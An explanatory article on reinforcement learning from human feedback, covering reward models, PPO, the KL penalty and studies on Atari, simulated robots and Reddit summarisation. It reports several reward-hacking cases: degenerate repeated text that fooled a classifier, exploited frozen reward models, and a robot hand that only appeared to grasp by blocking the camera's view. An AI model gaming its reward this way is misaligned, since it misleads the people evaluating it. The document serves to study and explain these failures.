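# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: InstructGPT, its predecessors, and its use in chat, code and driving

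## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs, such as answers to the same question, and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices so that it can score new outputs. The system being trained then produces more outputs, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Most people know the method through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, but researchers had tried it on simulated robots and video games years earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's modern form to two 2011 papers that replaced numerical rewards with preferences between behaviours. The name came into use roughly ten years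 after those papers.

RLHF is now one of several ways to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside two others. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards scores the model's answers with a check, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, instead of human opinion. RLHF is used for qualities that people notice but cannot easily quantify, such as tone and style.

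### Goals that are easier to recognise than to specify

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that turns what happened into a number. A video game's score can serve as one, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Anyone can see whether a table is clean, but it is unclear how to calculate this from the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for the absence of visible crumbs might push them onto the floor.

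Some tasks can't be taught by demonstration. For example, a person has no way to demonstrate good movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that good demonstrations may be unavailable, and that many different rewards could explain the same demonstration, so the goal behind it is hard to recover. A learner that works from demonstrations also struggles to do better than the demonstrator. Finally, people often behave differently from how they would like a machine to behave, so a driver who brakes late may not want a car that does. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) set out to overcome the limits of imitation, using demonstrations to get a game-playing system started and human preferences to improve on them.

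Demonstrations are plentiful for text, but imitating them trains a model for the wrong objective. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. Lambert gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. A web page might well continue that way, but someone asking who was president would want only the name.

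Fine-tuning on good answers fixes much of this, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give three reasons why it still does not aim at quality:

- The training objective has no distinction between an important error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym.
- It rewards the model for making every human example likely, including the bad ones.
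- The model learns by continuing human text but at the time of use has to continue its own, so small mistakes can lead it into territory it never saw in training.

In the Stanford lecture slides *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang adds that open-ended writing has no single right answer to imitate. Lambert stresses that SFT only shows the model text to copy, while a comparison also shows it what to avoid.

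Stiennon and colleagues extended the argument to cars, remarking that imitating human driving may be much less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences, but they offered no experiment on this. Even for text, they could not afford the most direct test, which was to spend the same labour on high-quality demonstrations and compare the results. The argument that imitation trains for the wrong objective is strong, but it is less certain how much of the gap between imitation and preference training better demonstrations could close.

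### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment it reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. At first the rule is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the thermostat heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. It learns this only from the rewards that follow its actions, without ever being shown the correct action.

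In a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing text. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole response. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the training program draws a prompt, the model writes one response, the reward model returns one number, and the episode ends. This is simpler than the thermostat example because a response does not determine the next prompt. A game-playing or driving system still needs episodes with many steps, since each action changes what it faces next.

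### The loop, step by step

1. Developers choose a starting model. For text this is a pretrained language model, usually after SFT.
2. The model produces several outputs for each of many inputs.
3. Labelers, people hired to judge under written instructions, say which output is better.
4. The developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
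6. The developers sample outputs from the changed policy, collect fresh comparisons, retrain the reward model and go round again.

A reward model lets a small number of human judgements guide a much larger amount of training. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it far too time-consuming for a person to reward all of it directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone. For this task, 5,000 human choices were enough to guide training on two million sampled continuations, or 400 for every choice.

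Labelers compare outputs because absolute scores worked poorly. In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as the model improved and labelers got used to better text, and careless workers could pass quality checks by answering 7 or 8 every time. Comparisons don't require labelers to share a scale. They carry less information than ideal ratings would, but were almost as useful in the team's synthetic tests.

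### From comparisons to scores

The reward model for text is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It has to find scores that make the labelers' choices likely, and for that it needs a rule linking scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

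P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In the reward model, two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output has about a 62% chance if the gap is 0.5 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3.

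Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fitted what the labeler did:

loss = −log P(the chosen output preferred to the other)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73%. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and the training step widens the gap. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the step narrows the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less expected choice pushes the gap harder.

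Labelers do not all agree, so their comparisons push the gap between two outputs' scores in opposite directions. If 73% of labelers prefer output A, the pushes balance when A's score is about 1 higher. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one output, which can differ from how much better it is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a wide gap, while an output with a serious error may still score higher if only a third of labelers catch the error.

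The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a fairly crude assumption about people. It puts every output on a single scale, as if all labelers had the same taste plus some noise. The noise can be large. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one output is far better, but a tired person can press the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction for the pair above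 from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

### From scores to a changed policy

Once developers have a reward model, they can use any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm. The original language-model work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for simulated robots and Atari games.

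In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and PPO compares each response's score with that estimate. If the estimate is 0.7, for example, PPO makes the tokens of a response that scored 1.2 more likely and those of a response that scored 0.3 less likely. This comparison removes much of the noise from easy prompts, where every response scores well and PPO would otherwise tend to make all of them more likely.

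The "proximal" in PPO refers to keeping each new policy close to the one before. PPO reuses a batch for several updates, which saves effort but risks a large overcorrection, because the batch came from a policy that is already out of date. So the algorithm caps the benefit of any one change. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 10% brings no further gain once its probability passes 12%. Changes that make matters worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this cap and −0.39 with no cap or penalty at all. The cap clearly matters, although the average without it fell below zero because of a very bad result on one task.

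RLHF does not require PPO. Christiano and colleagues used two older algorithms. Among later methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function.

### The KL penalty

PPO's cap limits each step, but many small steps can still move the policy far from where it started. This is dangerous because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those the labelers saw. Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgement with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative product reviews, and let the policy maximise the classifier's score freely. The policy learned to produce strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which it repeated word for word after quite different story openings. The classifier rated this text 99.97% positive.

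The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β × log(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the output's probability under the current policy, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a coefficient the developers choose. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty.

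With β = 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, an output that scores 1.2 and has a log-ratio of 5 gets a reward of 1.2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.1. A log-ratio of 5 means the current policy is about 150 times as likely to produce the output as the starting model was. Another output that scores 2.0 but has a log-ratio of 60 gets 2.0 − 0.02 × 60 = 0.8, so the output with the lower score gets the higher reward. A log-ratio of 60 is a factor of about 10²⁶, but a 200-token response reaches it if the probability of each token rises by only 35%.

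With β at 0.01, the same two outputs would receive rewards of 1.15 and 1.4, and their order would flip. If β is too high, the policy hardly learns, and if β is too low, the policy drifts into reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main models. Because reward models differ in scale, β values are not directly comparable between projects.

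Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty for two reasons. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it preserves variety, since a policy that collapsed onto a single response would incur a large penalty. In their storytelling work, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation.

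Ziegler and colleagues also give an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 0.02, if two outputs began equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy would produce it about 150 times as often as the other. An output with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its score. Real training only approximates this policy. In a test where they could estimate the optimum, their trained policies were still well short of it after two million samples.

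### Why the loop needs fresh comparisons

Even with the penalty, the policy's outputs become less like the ones the reward model learned from as training continues. New comparisons bring the reward model up to date, but how often this is necessary seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training gave better results for summarising articles, but for changing the style of a story, comparisons of the starting model's outputs alone did as well.

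Continuous collection was hard to run, though. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and by the time quality checks caught a careless labeler, that person's answers might already have shaped the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting comparisons in large separate batches was a better compromise, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same. Developers sometimes repeat the loop fewer times than published diagrams suggest. Ouyang and colleagues say the process can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

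### Three meanings of "critic"

The literature uses "critic" in three senses. One is the everyday sense of a person who judges, which in RLHF means the person whose comparisons train the reward model.

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has a technical meaning. Schulman and colleagues present PPO as an algorithm in "Actor-Critic Style", where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The critic learns to predict reward from the rewards the policy earns, but it does not determine what is rewarded.

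More recently, "critic" has also come to mean a model that judges another model's output or points out its faults, sometimes to help a person judge it. "AI critic" is a clearer name for such a model. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people evaluate output on tasks where they cannot easily do so unaided. A reward model is similar, but it only gives a score, which it learns to do from human choices, and does not explain what is wrong.

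### Five questions to ask of any system

The term "human feedback" covers systems that differ in almost every part of the loop, including some with no reward model and some where people no longer make the judgements. The answers to five questions show what a given system does.

- Who judges? Ouyang and colleagues say plainly that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and makes no claim to capture human values in general.
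- What do the judges see? A fault that does not show in the clip or text in front of them cannot affect their choice. They may also lack context, since a labeler who reads a prompt has to guess what its author wanted.
- How does the judgement become a reward? It may pass through comparisons and a Bradley–Terry score, or through ratings, written criticism or a fixed rule.
- What limits the optimisation? The KL penalty is one answer, and fresh comparisons are another.
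- How do the developers measure success? Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, because a good result may only show that the model has learned their habits. Their own summarising model was a case in point. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, although it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

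## Comparing short clips of simulated robots and Atari games

Success is easier to measure in simulated robot tasks and old video games because each has a true score. Researchers can hide that score from the system, train it on human comparisons alone, and then use the score to check how well it did. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, did this with eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. The team trained a reward model on these choices. At the same time, they used the reward model's scores to train an agent, the program that moves the robot or plays the game, and the agent produced new clips for the contractors to compare.

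### What came before

An earlier line of work had people reward single actions. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had trainers watch a program play Tetris and send a positive or negative signal after it placed a piece. A linear model learned to predict the signal from 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and the program chose the placement with the highest predicted signal. Nine trainers, four of them with no computer science background, got it to clear about 66 lines a game by the third game. The closest rival in the comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines a game. But TAMER had more or less peaked by the third game, while some of the slower systems went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

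TAMER chooses each action to maximize only the next reward, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered its consequences. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people judge only what happens in the clip, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns which earlier actions lead to it.

Earlier work had also compared stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues with the same basic approach and Wilson and colleagues with a similar way of asking for preferences, but both groups had worked on smaller problems with hand-coded features. Akrour's group showed people whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips and gathered about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

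### Summing a score over a clip

A labeler gives one answer per pair of clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step from what the agent observes (o) and does (a), and the clip's score is the sum:

R(clip) = r(o₀, a₀) + r(o₁, a₁) + … + r(oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)

The two sums then go into the Bradley–Terry formula. An Atari clip has 25 steps. Suppose the reward model scores every step of clip A at 0.1, for a total of 2.5. Clip B gets 0.1 for 20 steps and −0.3 for the five in which the ball slips past the paddle, for a total of 0.5. The gap is 2, so the formula predicts an 88% chance that a labeler prefers A. If the labeler calls a tie, the training target is 50% for each clip, and if the labeler clicks "can't tell", the pair is left out of training.

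A single comparison cannot show which moment made a person prefer one clip, since the loss raises the score of every step in the chosen clip equally. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that over many comparisons, the steps that often appear in preferred clips end up with high scores. The agent then gets useful feedback well before it wins or loses a point.

Summing rewards also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes using regret instead, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes two clips that both have a summed reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other has less. The summed model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer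 either clip, whereas the regret model predicts that they will favour the one with lower regret. The follow-up reports that regret describes real human preferences better.

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models agree when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. Christiano and colleagues' clips generally started from different states and came from the middle of play. But their instructions told contractors to judge only the events they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which probably made the sum a better model of their answers.

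### Choosing which clips to show

Because human time is scarce, the system tries to select informative pairs of clips for people to compare. It trains three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons so far, and uses the average of their normalised scores as the agent's reward. To select pairs, it draws ten times as many candidates as it needs, uses each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

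For example, if three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person prefers the left clip, the person's answer can improve at least two of them. If all three predict 50%, they rate the clips as about equally good, and a person would probably find the choice hard. Selecting pairs by how much the predictions differ favours the first pair, whereas selecting by the uncertainty of the average prediction would treat both pairs the same, since both average 50%.

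Choosing the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most is sensible, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The same group's follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble because it was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates.

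### Why comparisons and why clips

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them, mainly because the comparisons were more consistent, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested whether comparisons would still help if scores were perfect. A program that knew the true reward supplied the exact total for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict those totals. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from totals, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

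Comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than the other. A labeler gives the same answer for gains of 10 and 11 as for gains of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs connect the two cases. In the submarine game Seaquest, the follow-up found that preferences failed to capture how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies.

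The clip length was a compromise between information and judging time. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even very short clips, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time began to increase in proportion to clip length.

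### Results against the true reward

To hide the goal, the researchers blacked out the Atari score and stopped telling the agent when an episode had ended. Ending an episode when a robot falls over can reveal that falling is bad. They also removed the robots' penalty for using large forces, because a person watching a video can't see force.

Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play the game for five minutes.

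| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eight robot tasks | 700 | Roughly 35–60 minutes | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | About 5 hours | From failure on Qbert to better than the true reward on Enduro |
| Backflip | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Forward movement on one leg |
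| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | About an hour | Almost exactly level for much of the episode |

The team also ran the method with synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes the task easier to learn.

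The Atari games were harder than the simulated robots. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never matched it, though they improved a lot. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the method failed to work at all in games like Qbert and Breakout.

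Agents trained on human labels outscored those trained on the true reward in two tasks. Contractors judging Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to put standing upright first, and their labels guided the agent better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores. Labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from that. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well on Enduro from the true score, so part of this advantage reflects a weak baseline. Each human-label result also comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

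People judged only a tiny part of what the agents did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. The conference abstract gives about 0.1%, and a later revision less than 1%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of labels much further would save little.

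### The backflip

The last three tasks in the table had no existing reward to recover. For the backflip, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours while a person answered some 900 questions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor including the robot's height, and produced a backflip they considered much less elegant.

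This is a good example of a goal that people can recognise more easily than write down. It is a weaker test of untrained labelers, because the researchers gave the feedback on all three new behaviours and judged the results themselves. The Enduro task, in which the agent had to keep pace with other cars instead of passing them, is an early task related to the driving research that learned preferences from pairs of trajectories. The agent kept pace for long stretches but had trouble when the background changed.

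### Endless rallies and a hand that seemed to grasp

To test whether people had to keep giving feedback throughout training, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repeating rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Leike and colleagues explain that once feedback stops, the reward model must predict rewards for situations nobody has judged, and it may overestimate them, which leads the agent to seek those situations out.

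In a harsher version of this test, the follow-up took reward models from successful runs, which had learned from comparisons throughout training, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. A reward model that was good enough for one agent still had loopholes that another could find. When people kept labeling during training, they could mark such behavior as bad soon after it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

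OpenAI describes another well-known failure, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences correctly, but the labelers were mistaken because the video gave them too little sense of depth. Fresh labels of the same kind would have strengthened the error. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distance.

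### Starting from demonstrations

Agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are so rare and hard to reach that the agents never did anything worth preferring. The 2018 follow-up first trained each agent on recordings of an expert playing, between three and nine episodes per game, and then on comparisons as before. With about 1,000 synthetic comparisons, this beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but they made results worse in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

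The follow-up also reports cases where human guidance worked less well than in Ant and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Labelers also made clear mistakes on 5–10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

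### Actions over time and labels during training

These agents act in a world that responds to them, whereas RLHF for language models usually treats a whole response as one action with one score. An Atari agent has to give up something now for a reward later. It discounts a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. In these games, 100 steps take nearly seven seconds, or four times the length of a clip. This is how judgements of short clips can train much longer behaviour. Lambert notes that RLHF for language models usually has no discounting.

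The other difference is that people label while the agent trains. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest arrived at a falling rate, down to half the initial rate after two million frames. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, to keep up with the agent's current behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticises the method for needing thousands of labels and constant human supervision. But Christiano and colleagues' agents began with random behaviour, so there was no sensible starting policy that a KL penalty could keep them close to, and fresh labels were their main protection against over-optimisation. Later language-model projects started from a policy that could already write, so they could rely on the penalty while collecting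 labels in large batches.

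## Summarising Reddit posts (Stiennon et al., 2020)

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used 60,000 human choices per dataset to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, but the labelers liked the results far more than the researchers did. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, a group that included most of the earlier team, tried again on Reddit posts. They used larger models, collected labels in large batches and supervised the labelers much more closely. Labelers preferred the new models' summaries to the ones Reddit users had written, and the researchers' own judgements mostly matched theirs. The team also deliberately trained some models too far against the reward model, to find out when it stops being a useful guide.

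### Labelers who rewarded copying

Labelers preferred the 2019 model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The 774-million-parameter model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that simply copied the first three sentences beat the model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The one advantage of copying was accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The instructions warned labelers against invented information but didn't mention copying, so copied summaries met the criteria labelers were given.

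This does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, so the researchers suspected some labelers of taking a shortcut. Researchers and labelers had different standards. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeler picked the same best summary out of four only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

During training on the project's storytelling task, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text but was trained to produce whatever labelers liked least. Labelers were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a run that is going wrong.

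### Closer work with the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues made two changes. They sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, retraining the reward model each time on all the labels collected so far. They also worked much more closely with the labelers. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on video calls. The team paid by the hour, not per comparison, which removed one incentive to rush. It also dismissed the weakest performers.

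Labelers first read each of two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then compared the summaries with the post in view and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The reward model's loss used only their choice, not their confidence.

On one set of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap between researchers and labelers had therefore closed, although these percentages are not comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers slightly less often, about 73% of the time. A majority vote of three labelers would have raised agreement, but the team usually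 collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Dropping low-confidence labels to clean the data made the reward model worse.

The labelers' view of copied summaries is a more direct sign that their standard had changed. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In the new project, summaries copied from the start of a post did poorly. The team had filtered out weak human-written summaries, which may explain part of the difference, but a reversal that large suggests that the labelers' training also mattered.

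The labelers learned to judge summaries by the researchers' own standard. A good summary had to convey the post faithfully to someone who would read only the summary, and accuracy mattered more than brevity or style. The researchers thought it acceptable to rely on their own judgement for summaries, but wrote that the people affected should help define good behaviour on more contested tasks. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

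### The posts and the models

The data came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. They also required each summary to have between 24 and 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length on people's choices between summaries. This left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. The researchers avoided training on news because copying an article's opening sentences already works very well as a summary.

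Stiennon et al. used models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, then served as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of summaries written by humans, supervised models and several generations of policies trained on earlier labels.

Ziegler and colleagues had used a single network for the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks, which stopped the value function's early updates from damaging what the policy had learned in pretraining. Policies trained this way earned clearly more reward, but the extra network used more memory.

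### What labelers preferred

The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. The 1.3B model trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7B feedback model won about 70%. When labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave this model's summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for those of the 6.7B supervised model. Feedback helped most with coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

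Some of that coverage came from writing longer summaries. The feedback models had learned to use most of the 48 tokens, and labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which two models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates what labelers would choose if both summaries were equally long. With this correction, the 6.7B model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

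About 46% of the word pairs in the 6.7B feedback model's summaries matched the post, a slightly smaller share than in the supervised model's, so copying did not account for the feedback model's lead.

The models also worked on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which they had never trained on. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
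|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model's summaries were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news, though they were only a little over half as long. But labelers rated the first three sentences of the article highest, as labelers had in 2019. The researchers examined 143 comparisons to see whether this was another labeling failure and concluded that it mostly was not. In 20 of the comparisons, labelers rated the opening sentences at least three points above the reference summary. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was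 not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, which editors often wrote for readers who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labelers' preference for opening sentences was therefore more defensible on news than on Reddit.

### Cost and the missing comparison

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of paid work. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. The team could not afford equally expensive demonstrations, so the models behind the 61% and 43% figures differ in both training method and data quality. The figures show only that learning from trained labelers' feedback works better than imitating ordinary Reddit users.

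The training method also works outside OpenAI. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the finding that performance improves with model size, using Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each size. Their two larger models beat the 1.3B model OpenAI had released. The judge was GPT-3.5 instead of a person, so the result is better evidence that the algorithm works than that people prefer the summaries it produces.

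### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore raised accuracy by only three or four points. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model predicted labelers' choices almost as well as another labeler could.

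The researchers also wrote sets of test cases with a known better answer. In one set, labelers made small edits to improve a summary. The 6.7B reward model gave the edited version the higher score about 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. In another, the researchers swapped who did what to whom in a summary. The reward model scored the correct version higher in 97% of cases.

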